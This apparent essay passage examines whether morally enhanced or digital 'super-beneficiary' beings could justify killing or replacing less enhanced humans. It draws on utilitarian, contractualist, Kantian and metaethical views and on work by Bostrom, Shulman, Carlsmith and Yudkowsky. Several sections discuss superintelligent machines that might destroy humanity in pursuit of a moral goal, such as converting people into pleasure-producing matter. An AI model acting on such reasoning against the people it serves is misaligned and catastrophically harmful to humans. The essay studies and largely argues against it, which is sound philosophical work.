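Preference utilitarianism seems better suited to protecting the million, because it counts their wish to live directly. It holds that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, weighted by strength. If the wishes of the enhanced weigh as much as the welfare that satisfying them would bring, each wish to live is opposed by a hundred wishes worth ten units each. It must therefore weigh more than 1,000 units, the value of an enhanced agent's entire future, to prevail.

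A person who would give up everything she owns to stay alive shows that this wish is stronger than her other wishes, but it is hard to establish whether it is stronger than somebody else's. Shulman and Bostrom explain that the standard way of deriving the strength of preferences from choices only compares preferences within one person, so comparing two people requires a further convention. One convention gives everyone an equal say by setting each person's death at 0 and the best future open to her at 1. For an enhanced agent, the additional ten units are then worth 0.01, so a hundred such gains are worth 1. A less enhanced person's wish to live is also worth 1, so preference utilitarianism would permit either choice.

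The enhanced sincerely believe that the million ought to die, so presumably they want it for moral reasons as well as for the sake of resources. A hundred million moral preferences would easily break the tie. But the enhanced were supposed to form their moral view by weighing everyone's preferences, and if that view then counted as a further preference, it would help to justify itself. A preference utilitarian has good reason to leave it out. Doing so already departs from the simple idea that all preferences count, which has other problems too. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, rejects pure preference utilitarianism partly because it would have to give weight to what sadists want.

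### One person at a time

Total utilitarianism and preference utilitarianism both weigh the loss of one life against the sum of small gains to many people. The best-known theory that does not is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. To decide this, one compares the objections that individuals have on their own behalf. A less enhanced person objects to a principle permitting the killing because she would lose 200 units and her life. An enhanced agent objects to a principle forbidding it because he would go without ten. A hundred million agents share his objection, but their objections don't combine into a larger one, because nobody has to bear the combined loss.

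In Scanlon's example, an accident at a television station traps a technician called Jones under equipment that gives him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks the staff must rescue him at once, however many viewers there are. Readers who agree accept that many small pleasures don't always add up to a reason for letting one person suffer badly.

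*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Shulman and Bostrom blur the distinction between one strong claim and many weak ones. They define a being with an exceptionally strong claim to resources as one that gets more welfare out of them than any human could, but then cite the fact that digital minds could greatly outnumber humans as evidence for such beings. In the shared-territory case, the enhanced win on total utilitarianism entirely because of their numbers, since none of them has much to gain.

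Contractualism faces a difficulty if the resources are divided differently. Suppose the enhanced gave all the million's resources to one million of their own members, each of whom gained 1,000 units. Comparing one person's gain with another's loss would then favour the killing, by 1,000 units to 200. But contractualists can consider more than amounts of welfare. If a principle let people kill anyone whose resources they could use better, nobody's life would be secure, so each person has a reason to reject the principle however the killers divide the resources.

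### Persons and rights

Kant's principle, in one formulation, is that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. The killing violates the requirement to treat people as ends. A person has purposes of her own and can give and weigh reasons, and someone who ends her life against her will, for purposes she doesn't share, fails to respect her as such a being. The ban on treating people merely as means fits the case badly, because the enhanced don't use the million for anything and would do just as well if the million had never existed.

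Kant also distinguished things with a price, which an equivalent can replace, from persons, who have dignity and therefore no equivalent. A Kantian wouldn't weigh 1,000 units against 200, and she would reject Knutsson's happier replacements for the same reason. This doesn't rule out every killing of an unwilling person. Kant defended the death penalty for murder and most Kantians accept self-defence, but neither exception applies to the million, who have murdered nobody and pose no threat.

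Carlsmith discusses how people and AI systems with different values should treat one another, starting from the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that would turn the whole world into paperclips. He points out that utilitarianism is "omnicidal, too – at least in theory", since human bodies are unlikely to be the most efficient use of matter for producing pleasure. He contrasts this with ordinary morality, in which decent people treat someone's wish not to die as in itself a reason, though not always a decisive one, against killing her.

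Carlsmith then imagines a law-abiding sect who spend their money making paperclips and stack boxes of them in their gardens. Most people would find this a waste, but in a liberal society it is the sect's own business. The enhanced might similarly complain that the million get much less welfare from 1% of the resources than others would. On the norms Carlsmith describes, using one's own property poorly doesn't give others a reason to seize it, still less to kill the owner. He accepts that people may cross such boundaries to prevent serious harm, such as the torture of children, but the million aren't harming anyone.

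An absolute ban on killing harmless people would hold even if killing the million were the only way to save a billion. Many people who believe in rights can't accept that, so they give the right to life a threshold. The right rules out killing for ordinary gains but gives way when enough is at stake.

The gains in the shared-territory case are five times the losses, the same ratio as in a familiar example in which a surgeon could kill one patient and use her organs to save five others with equally long lives ahead. Hardly anyone who believes in rights thinks the surgeon may do this. If thresholds work by comparing sums, a threshold high enough to protect the patient also protects the million.

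This protection could fail if there were more enhanced people. If there were two billion, each with ten units to gain, the gains would be a hundred times the losses, and with enough people the gains would exceed any finite threshold. A defender of rights can prevent this by adding that only harms comparable to death count towards the threshold, so small benefits never do, no matter how many people receive them. That brings the view closer to Scanlon's. The million would then be protected from any number of people who merely wanted better lives, though perhaps not from people who would otherwise die.

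### Extinction by agreement

Some philosophers argue for replacing humanity without endorsing any killing. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once people can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should bring about its own extinction to make room for them. Shiller emphasises the quality of these creatures' lives, whereas Dietrich's proposed machines would be morally better than humans.

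Shiller starts from the view, which most people accept, that it is wrong to gain a little now if it leaves future generations much worse off. This seems wrong even when the choice changes which people will exist, as climate policy probably does, so that no particular future person is worse off because of it. If so, it must be wrong because people are choosing a future with less welfare over one with more, not because they are harming particular individuals. Shiller infers that people also have reason to make small sacrifices for a much better future, such as one full of artificial creatures with excellent lives.

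Shiller considers the objection that people would lose something valuable, such as the depth that imperfection gives a life or the diversity that humans add to the world. He answers that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them and far more variety than humans have. He adds that if the human species has value in itself, a small community of humans could preserve it. The argument is deliberately speculative, and Shiller allows that readers may treat it as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

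Shiller rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it. Under his proposal, humanity would shrink over several generations, and the last humans would have the company of their artificial successors. His principle supports this restriction because it applies only when the loss to existing people is comparatively small, and for the million, dying is as great a loss as there could be. He doesn't claim that replacement is a duty, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have human children. His argument therefore gives the million, at most, a reason to have fewer human children.

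In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) constructs a similar argument to criticise it. He begins with Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which requires people who are going to have a child to choose the one with the best prospects among the children they could have. Applied to humanity as a whole, the principle seems to favour posthuman descendants. But it applies only to the choice of whom to create, so it gives nobody a reason to kill people who already exist.

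A total utilitarian can't draw this line in the same place. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson quotes, has asked why people would not step down in favour of beings who were wiser, more peaceful and much happier. He may have a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind. But if people refused, a total utilitarian would treat their refusal only as a drawback of replacing them, to be weighed against their successors' welfare. Shiller can treat the refusal as decisive because he doesn't claim that producing the most welfare always makes an act right.

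### The best act and the permissible ones

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom relied on the difference between the best act and a merely permissible one when he considered what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than people. One option was to have it do whatever is morally right and hope it would work out what that is. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), discussing the book, explains that Bostrom's major concern about this goal is that the morally right course may not be in humanity's interest. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true, the machine would have to produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, and it might do so by turning everything, including people, into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently.

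Bostrom also considered a less demanding goal. The machine would choose, from the morally permissible acts, the one people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This could allow people to survive even if their survival isn't morally best.

Letting wishes guide the choice among permissible acts helps the million less than it seems to. On the utilitarian theory that Haggstrom quotes, an act is permissible only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. If the units in the shared-territory case measure that balance, sharing falls short by 800 million units and isn't permissible, whatever anybody wants. On the theories of Scanlon and Kant, the killing isn't permissible, so the million are safe without appeal to their wishes. Wishes can decide between sharing and killing only if both are permissible, as on the equal-say version of preference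 utilitarianism. The result then depends on whose wishes count, and if everyone's do, the enhanced outnumber the million by a hundred to one.

Bostrom saw that some moral theories do not permit favouring humanity. He wrote that if hedonistic utilitarianism were true, he would still be inclined to keep one galaxy for human civilisation and give the rest of the universe over to producing pleasure. He acknowledged that this meant not always putting moral permissibility first.

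He and the philosopher Carl Shulman later worked out this sort of compromise in more detail. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources. They argue that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries because they might be cheap to run, think thousands of times faster than people, and enjoy more intense pleasures. They treat the possibility that such minds would also have a higher moral status as separate and more controversial. They write that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, people ought to transfer all resources to such beings and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. They compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the third is about 99.99% as good as the second, and for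 ordinary humans it might be over 90% as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

A total utilitarian who is certain of the theory must still judge the third policy wrong, because a better one is available. Shulman and Bostrom recommend it because it hedges against moral error, reflects the fact that people hold different moral views, and avoids conflict. The first reason also applies to the shared-territory case. Sharing is 99.2% as good as killing if total utilitarianism is true, but killing the million is about as wrong as anything could be if Scanlon or Kant is right. Enhanced agents who allowed even a modest chance that they had the wrong theory would therefore lose very little by sharing, and would avoid the risk of a catastrophic mistake.

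The hundred million could also offer the million a smaller share. Suppose that leaving them a hundredth of what they now use would reduce each enhanced agent's welfare by 0.1 units instead of ten. Sparing the million would then produce more total welfare than killing them as long as each still had more than ten units of welfare ahead, so the killing would be wrong even under total utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom can expect a tiny share to be generous because they assume astronomical wealth. The million might not survive on a hundredth of their present resources if the territory were no richer than before.

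*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, cites the compromise as a sign that utilitarians at AI companies would choose blissful machines over humans if forced to pick. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction.

Shulman and Bostrom worry more about getting both sides to keep such an agreement than about describing it. Both sides may find it attractive before they know which will be stronger, but the stronger side may later see no reason to keep it. In the shared-territory case, the enhanced are already stronger, so they can't gain anything by promising to share.

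Forbidding the killing also leaves open how much the million may keep. Shulman and Bostrom observe that under many theories with firm rules against killing and stealing, a state should still direct aid to those who need it or benefit from it most. They point out that if a state divided a basic income to benefit everyone equally, most of the money would go to digital minds that could live for a year on what keeps a human alive for a day. The million can reply that they make up just under 1% of the population and use 1% of the resources, which is almost an equal share. But they would lose that share under a rule that sends resources wherever they produce the most welfare, because the enhanced would get five times as much welfare from it. If the million then starved, the rule would have ended their lives just as the killing would have, but with more pain.

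## By whose standard is one agent morally better than another?

Total utilitarians have to approve of the killing in the shared-territory case, and Kantians have to condemn it. They would also disagree about which agents are morally better. Suppose a drug removes a doctor's reluctance to sacrifice one person to help many, and changes nothing else about her character. A total utilitarian would call this a moral enhancement, because she will now choose the act with the best results more often. A Kantian would say the drug has made her worse, because she is now willing to sacrifice one person for others. They can agree about everything the drug does to her brain and behaviour and still disagree about this, so the claim that she is morally enhanced has no definite meaning until someone specifies a moral standard.

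The choice of standard hardly matters in everyday cases, because the main theories agree that malice, racism and broken promises are bad. Someone who became kinder and less prejudiced would have improved by almost any of them. But the theories disagree about killing a million harmless people. The hundred million would not have decided to do it if they had improved by a Kantian standard. They would have if they had improved by a total utilitarian standard, but then their better judgement adds little to the case for killing. Anyone who accepts total utilitarianism can make the same calculation, and learning that the killers apply the theory well won't persuade anyone who rejects it.

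Proposals for real interventions have the same problem. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) examines Douglas's suggestion that weakening someone's aversion to certain racial groups would make her morally better. He thinks this aversion probably rests on false beliefs, which education can correct, and doubts that it is a gut reaction like a fear of spiders. He also doubts that any intervention could weaken only the aversions people are better off without. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Strawson, he asks whether we could have the feelings morality needs if we felt no strong aversion to someone who had tortured or murdered the people we love. Whoever designed the intervention would need a moral standard to decide which aversions to keep.

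Harris also disagrees with Persson and Savulescu, who emphasise stronger motivation to do what is right, about what has to improve. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) replies that morality is basically a matter of choosing, for reasons, what is best all things considered. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept that description and still disagree about what is best.

### Enhancement without a theory

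Schaefer and Savulescu, in *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (2016), propose improving how people reach moral judgements, without specifying which judgements they should reach. Building on the early work of the philosopher John Rawls, they pick out six factors: logical competence, conceptual understanding, empirical competence, openness, empathy and freedom from bias. People who do better on these should make the right decision more often. Similarly, courts prefer jurors who can follow the evidence and aren't related to the defendant, and they can choose them without knowing whether the defendant is guilty.

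In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer calls an enhancement direct if it aims at particular ideas, motives or behaviour, and indirect if it makes people's moral conclusions more reliable without specifying what those conclusions should be. Following John Stuart Mill, he argues that the value of disagreement counts against giving direct enhancements to large numbers of people.

The procedural approach partly succeeds, because utilitarians and Kantians can agree that moral judges should avoid contradicting themselves and get their facts right. They will find it harder to agree about empathy. Kant thought that helping someone out of duty has a moral worth that helping out of sympathy lacks, and some utilitarians complain that empathy leads people to favour one appealing victim over thousands of distant ones.

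Bias is even harder to judge, because one must know which considerations are irrelevant before calling someone biased for being moved by them. Being swayed by a defendant's hair colour is a bias on any theory, but a mother's special concern for her own child is a bias on some theories and a duty on others. Metzinger's imaginary machine classified the wish to live as a bias. If the designers of an enhancement classified it the same way, removing bias from the million would remove their objection to dying without answering it.

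Reasoning also depends on the convictions it starts from, so people who reason flawlessly may reach opposite conclusions. Harris imagines that the "god machine", the device for preventing immoral choices, convinces itself that sight and physical pleasure lead people into temptation, and so engineers all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. The machine need not make a logical or factual mistake to do this. More empathy might not stop it either, since the children would never know what they were missing.

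Procedural enhancement can give people who hold different theories a reason to prefer some judges to others, but it can't show that enhanced agents are better judges of this killing, because the two sides disagree about whether to respect the wish to live as a claim or correct it as a bias.

### Whom would the verdict bind?

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. It doesn't choose between utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. As *The Many Moral Realisms* (1986) observes, moral realists and their opponents differ very little in the particular moral claims they are willing to make, and both can say that the Nazis were really bad. But metaethical views differ on what the hundred million are claiming when they call the killing right, and on whether that claim binds the million.

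A requirement can bind someone in two ways. It can apply to her, so that others may correctly judge her by it, and it can give her a reason to comply. The rules of etiquette apply to a dinner guest who doesn't care about them, but they may give him no reason to use the right fork.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true, and that believing them isn't what makes them true. If the killing is right, it would still be right if all hundred million thought it wrong. When they judge it right, they are only reporting a fact, and the million can't change that fact by disagreeing.

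Even if morality requires the million to accept the killing, they may have no reason to comply. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) holds that moral requirements can apply to a rational person who has no reason to obey them. Railton adapts David Hume's sensible knave, who cheats and steals whenever it suits him. The knave understands justice and uses the concept to predict what other people will do. He admits that his attitude is unjust, but asks, "But what is that to me?" On Railton's view, one of the million could likewise admit that the killing was right and ask what that was to her. Other realists believe that moral facts give everyone reasons, whatever they want. If those realists are correct, and morality requires the million to accept the killing, they have a reason to accept it.

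**The ideal observer.** In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine every one of them vividly, has no personal stake or attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. The hundred million don't qualify, because they stand to gain from the killing, so their approval can't make it right. If an ideal observer would approve, the killing would be right from everyone's point of view, including the million's. But the million have a stake in whether they die, and Firth's definition doesn't explain why they should want what a disinterested stranger would approve of.

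**Idealised agreement.** Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), tries to close that gap. Roughly, he holds that an act is right in certain circumstances if everyone would, if fully rational, want it done in those circumstances. "Everyone" includes the victims, so the agreement of the hundred million would not be enough, even if they were fully rational. The million, if fully rational, would have to want the killing too. If they would, the verdict would bind them in both ways, since each of them would want the killing if she thought it through. If they would not, there would be no moral fact for or against the killing. Smith is optimistic that fully rational people would agree, partly because argument has already produced much moral agreement. A case in which one side gains a little and the other dies severely tests that optimism.

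Constructivists think that moral truths are the results of a procedure, or follow from the standpoint of anyone who has to decide what to do. *Contractarian Constructivism* (Milo 1995) defends a version on which moral truths are truths about the norms that hypothetical contractors would choose. The norms then depend largely on who the contractors are. If the less enhanced are among them and each contractor can reject a norm, the less enhanced can reject one that allows others to kill them. If only the enhanced take part, the less enhanced have not agreed to the result. Murphy (1999) also recalls the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's worry about Rawls, that an agreement between imaginary people might not bind real ones.

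Constructivists who start from the standpoint of a deciding agent also disagree. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing humanity in herself and in others. On her view, the hundred million are committed to sparing the million, whatever else they believe. Sharon Street holds that a person's reasons follow from what she values. On that view, the verdict gives one of the million a reason only if it follows from her own values.

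Relativists think that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the norms of some person or group. The killing may be right by the norms of the enhanced and wrong by those of the million, so the verdict doesn't bind the million unless they share the norms behind it. Rakić's claim that the decision is "morally superior" then has to mean superior by somebody's norms. The million's protest that the killing is wrong is also true only by their own norms, and the hundred million can truthfully reply that it isn't wrong by theirs.

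Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, suggests that an AI system would have an ethics of its own if it could derive its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. An agent could do all three and still have a terrible ethics. Lu also argues that relativism and realism, which philosophers developed with human beings in mind, may need substantial revision before they fit such agents. A relativist, for example, would have to decide whether a machine belongs to the society that built it or has norms of its own.

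### Reasons and motives

Bernard Williams, who also attacked the idea of an ideal observer, argued in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from the motives she already has. These motives include her desires, loyalties, projects and ways of judging things. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. He has no reason to drink the petrol, because his desire for gin wouldn't lead him to drink it if he knew the truth. Deliberation can involve imagining an option more fully as well as finding means to ends, and a person who does this may discover that she wants the option after all.

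Williams's other example comes from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army, because his ancestors were all soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. On Williams's account, if nothing in Owen's own motives would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated, his family is mistaken when it says he has a reason to.

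Suppose one of the million wants to bring up her daughter and finish building a boat. She knows all the facts and has listened carefully to the enhanced. Williams's view implies that she has no reason to accept her death if no sound deliberation from her motives leads to accepting it. The enhanced can call her selfish or stubborn, but they can't correctly say that she is ignoring a reason she has. A neighbour who is a total utilitarian and wants more than anything to see total welfare rise may have a reason to accept his own death, unless his other motives outweigh it.

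Williams's main argument is that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts. If a consideration could not move a person however clearly she thought, she could not act on it, and Williams sees little sense in calling it her reason. Korsgaard replies that this leaves open what counts as sound deliberation. She believes that practical reason itself commits everyone to certain moral principles. If so, anyone can reach them through sound deliberation, whatever motives they start with.

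Externalists reject Williams's condition altogether. Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive to treat her better. Scanlon replied that calling the man cruel or inconsiderate implies that he fails to see reasons that apply to him. Externalists could add that someone who doesn't care about being in agony next year still has a reason to avoid that agony.

The million may need externalism more than the enhanced do, because they want to say that the hundred million have a reason to spare them. If the enhanced have no motive that would lead them to do so, Williams's view implies that they have no such reason. If one of the million insists that the enhanced have a reason to spare her whatever they want, she has to accept that she might have a reason to die even if she wants to live. But externalism only makes such a reason possible. To show that she has one, the enhanced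 have to defend the moral theory that supports the killing. They also have to show that this reason outweighs all her reasons to live.

### When morality commands something abhorrent

In his essay *The Moral Void* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines a stone tablet built into the fabric of the universe with morality written on it. Someone finally reads it and finds the words "Pain Is Good". Yudkowsky asks why anyone should follow an external morality that requires killing people. He suggests that readers consider what they would have wanted the tablet to say, and then perhaps do that.

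Yudkowsky worries that the right word can switch off people's moral judgment. In 1966 the psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 Israeli schoolchildren the biblical account of Joshua's army killing everyone in Jericho, and 66% approved of what Joshua had done. Another 168 children read the same story about a "General Lin" in a Chinese kingdom 3,000 years ago, and only 7% approved. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to the word "God", but the stories also differed in whether the killers were the children's own people, so national loyalty may explain part of the gap. Either way, approval depended heavily on who had carried out the massacre, and the phrase "morally enhanced" could influence adults' judgment in a similar way.

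His question can mean two things. One is how anybody could know that the tablet is right about morality. An abhorrent command is some evidence that it isn't. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone who thinks that beavers live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers. Similarly, a tablet that reversed enough of what people believe about right and wrong would not be about right and wrong. This argument can't rule out a single surprising command, because enhanced agents who agreed with ordinary people about promises, kindness and theft would plainly be talking about morality, even if they were wrong about the million.

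One can also ask why anyone should obey the tablet if it is right. One commenter on the essay replied that he would conclude his intuition about pain was mistaken and try to follow the tablet, because that is what "morality" means. He has a point if "right" means "what there is most reason to do", since it makes no sense to ask for a reason to do what one has most reason to do. On Railton's view the question does make sense, and some people may have no reason to obey.

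The same commenter objected that he couldn't write his own tablet, because a psychopath could do the same. Another called the argument dangerous, since people could use it to dismiss any moral conclusion they disliked. Both objections apply here. If the million may follow the morality they would have wished for, the hundred million may presumably follow theirs, which includes killing the million. Yudkowsky's question gives people a reason to re-examine an abhorrent command, but it doesn't give either side a better claim.

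### One's own better self

The enhanced might appeal to the judgment each of the million would have if enhanced, rather than to their own. Rakić allows for existing people to become post-persons, so the better judge could be an improved version of the person who is going to die.

What Rosati (1995) calls ideal adviser theories define what is good for a person as what a fully informed version of her would want for her. Unlike Firth's observer, who judges for everyone what is right, each adviser judges only what is good for one person. Loeb (1995) traces these theories to the intuitions that a person's good must have some connection with what moves her, and that the motives she would have if she were fully informed are better than the ones she has now.

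In Railton's version, an ordinary person, A, becomes A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. For example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. On Railton's account, clear fluids are therefore what is good for Lonnie.

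Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. The philosophy of such advisers interests some AI researchers as well, and Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, set out four of Sobel's objections:

- A person's ideal selves at different times may give conflicting advice.
- If the adviser has to live each possible life and forget it before living the next, suddenly remembering them all may not be much like having lived them, and so may not equip her to judge them.
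- The experience might drive her mad.
- After knowing something close to perfection, she might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

The last objection matters most for the million. People sometimes say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage, and an ideal self might see an ordinary life the same way, even if that life is good and seems unbearable only by comparison. Someone used to expecting 1,000 units of welfare, as the enhanced do, could find it unbearable to expect only 200, as a less enhanced person does.

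Rosati's objections are different, but they also support the million's case. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person may not care about what her adviser cares about. Someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of complete insensitivity, the adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer one of them. Norlin thinks this shows only that such a being is hard to imagine. But Rosati's point about caring applies even if the adviser is real and wants the ordinary self dead.

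Railton anticipated the danger of the comparison eight years before Sobel's article. He asks what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, not what A+ wants for himself or whether A+ would enjoy being A. A blog discussion, *Ideal agent theories* (2004), suggests picturing A himself gaining full cognitive powers for a frozen moment, just long enough to decide. The judgement about A's life is then A's own rather than a superior stranger's.

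Railton admits that A+ may find it psychologically impossible to set aside his present desires completely. He treats this as a measurement problem, because giving someone the knowledge to judge his interests may also change what he wants. He adds that facts about A's body, tastes and circumstances, rather than A+'s opinion, make something good for A. Similarly, a perfectly informed physicist may judge that a uranium sample has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate, but her judgement doesn't give it that chance. If A+ recoils from A's life only because he has got used to a better one, his reaction is a faulty measure of what is good for A. This is a good answer, but telling a faulty measure from a sound one requires some idea of what is good for A that doesn't depend on A+.

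*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes a case in which Railton's question still gives the wrong result. A wants above all never to become less intelligent than he was before, and would rather die if he did. A+ may keep this desire. When A+ imagines being in A's condition, he imagines a steep decline and so wants to die, even though A hasn't declined at all. One proposed repair is to ask A+ what he wants on the hypothesis that he is A and always has been. He can then use everything he knows without treating A's normal abilities as a loss. The same repair would help with the million. Each ideal self would consider whether 200 units are worth having for someone who has never expected 1,000.

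Muehlhauser and Williamson discuss these objections because of Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition, a goal for a superintelligent machine. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the machine would act on the wishes that most existing people would share if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and knew themselves perfectly. Nearly everyone might still want not to be turned into paperclips, while disagreeing about pizza toppings. Extrapolated volition is a method for finding out what people value, not a definition of value, so it could still be useful despite some mistakes that would refute an ideal adviser theory. But it would be a large mistake if the machine killed people because their extrapolated selves despised them.

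Muehlhauser and Williamson consider replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. The machine would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and some of these versions would vote and trade with one another. Conflicting advisers could then reach a decision without any of them having to live several lives and forget them. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that this may not answer the objection about being better off dead. If every member has known a much higher form of existence, they may all share a contempt for ordinary life, which counting more of their votes won't correct. The parliament would need members who had improved only a little, or each member would have to vote as if she had always been the ordinary person.

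The writer Gwern, summarising Sobel in *Against utilitarianism*, dismisses the idea of an ideal self that wishes people dead as obvious anthropomorphism. That may be fair if the adviser is a machine that calculates what is good for someone, but it is less convincing if the adviser is supposed to be that same person, with her own psychology. A reader's comment on the summary quotes an argument by the philosopher David Enoch that challenges the whole approach. It makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the watch is meant to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and there would be no reason to improve it. Likewise, an ideal self who tracks what is good for someone can be wrong about whether that person should die. If her preferences instead determine what is good, her defenders have to explain why they idealised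 her.

Even an accurate adviser might lack authority. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of her own motives. Someone who longs to be wiser then has a reason of her own to listen to her wiser self. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* argues that a theory based on such advice can only produce internal reasons, because the advice depends so heavily on the recipient's psychology. The enhanced would therefore have to make their case to each of the million separately, from what she cares about, because they can't use the million's ideal selves to show that every one of them has a reason to die.

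Carlsmith goes further in *On the limits of idealized values*. He doubts that idealised selves can provide a privileged standard of value, and thinks people can choose how much authority to give the attitudes of hypothetical beings. One of the million could trust her ideal self about which medicine to take or what career would suit her, and still refuse to accept its judgment that she should die.

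## Should the less enhanced believe the verdict?

Suppose the hundred million and the million in the shared-territory case now agree that people have a right not to be killed, and that this right gives way only when enough is at stake. The hundred million conclude that enough is at stake here. The million look at the same territory and resources and can't see that it is. Since both sides use the same standard, one of them must have misapplied it, and the million have to ask how likely it is that the mistake is theirs. Whether they would also have to obey a verdict they believed is a separate question.

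### Agar's case for deferring

Agar thinks people should defer to sincere beings with superior minds, at least about moral status. Nobody can say what would give a being a higher moral status than a person. We can imagine someone who absorbs a twenty-volume dictionary in minutes without seeing why she would count for more than her neighbours. Agar thinks we should expect this difficulty, because if higher status consists in a higher form of practical reasoning, people who lack that capacity won't properly understand it. He compares this to understanding the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Anyone who really understands that proof can work through its key steps with pencil and paper, however slowly. Similarly, anyone who really understood how post-persons reason could do some of that reasoning herself, and so would be a post-person, though perhaps a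 less able one.

Ordinary people would therefore have to take someone else's word for it, as they often do in mathematics. It still seems absurd to Agar that 0.999... recurring equals 1, but he believes it because people with better mathematical judgement do. He also appeals to Smith's ideal of full rationality. Enhanced beings would fall short of it too, but they would know every morally relevant fact that persons know and more, so Agar thinks their conclusions are more likely to survive at the limit of inquiry.

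The mathematical example helps Agar less than it seems to. A sceptical pupil can start from 1/3 = 0.333..., multiply both sides by three, and see for herself that 1 = 0.999.... If she doubts that endless decimals can be multiplied this way, she can find the proof in a textbook. She also has good reason to trust mathematicians about proofs she can't follow, because engineers use their results to build bridges that stay up. On Agar's own account, the million can't follow the reasoning behind a higher moral status at all, so they would need some other reason to trust it, comparable to the evidence from bridges.

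Knowing more does not always bring a judge closer to the truth. A juror who has heard the whole prosecution case and none of the defence knows more than someone who has heard neither, but she may be more likely to convict an innocent man.

### What is troubling about moral deference

Philosophers also disagree about moral deference between ordinary people. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Although few people mind letting a phone choose their route, many would feel uneasy about asking it whether to eat a steak and simply believing the answer.

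Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, holds that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so. In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking further, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor may now do the right thing without understanding what makes it right. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and Sarah McGrath both argue that this kind of deference is incompatible with morally worthy action.

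In a 2011 article, McGrath treats this unease as a puzzle for moral realists. If there are moral facts, and some people are better placed to discover them, relying on those people should seem no stranger than relying on a geographer.

These complaints give the million little reason to think the verdict false. People can hold a true belief without understanding why it is true. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, grants that testimony gives people at most knowledge, not understanding, but doubts that they would understand more by disregarding reliable testimony. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the unease about moral deference by comparing it with deference to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If that explanation is right, people should not feel this unease about deferring to a judge they know to be superior.

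Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, goes further and argues that deference can be a duty. He holds that, other things being equal, people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, which sometimes requires deferring to a moral expert. He accepts that there is something "fishy" about this, and traces it to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgement, which respond to the particular good or bad thing and not to the bare fact that it is good or bad. His argument applies more strongly to the hundred million enhanced than to the million, because the enhanced are about to kill people. They therefore run the greater risk of doing something terribly wrong and have the stronger duty to look for a better judge than themselves.

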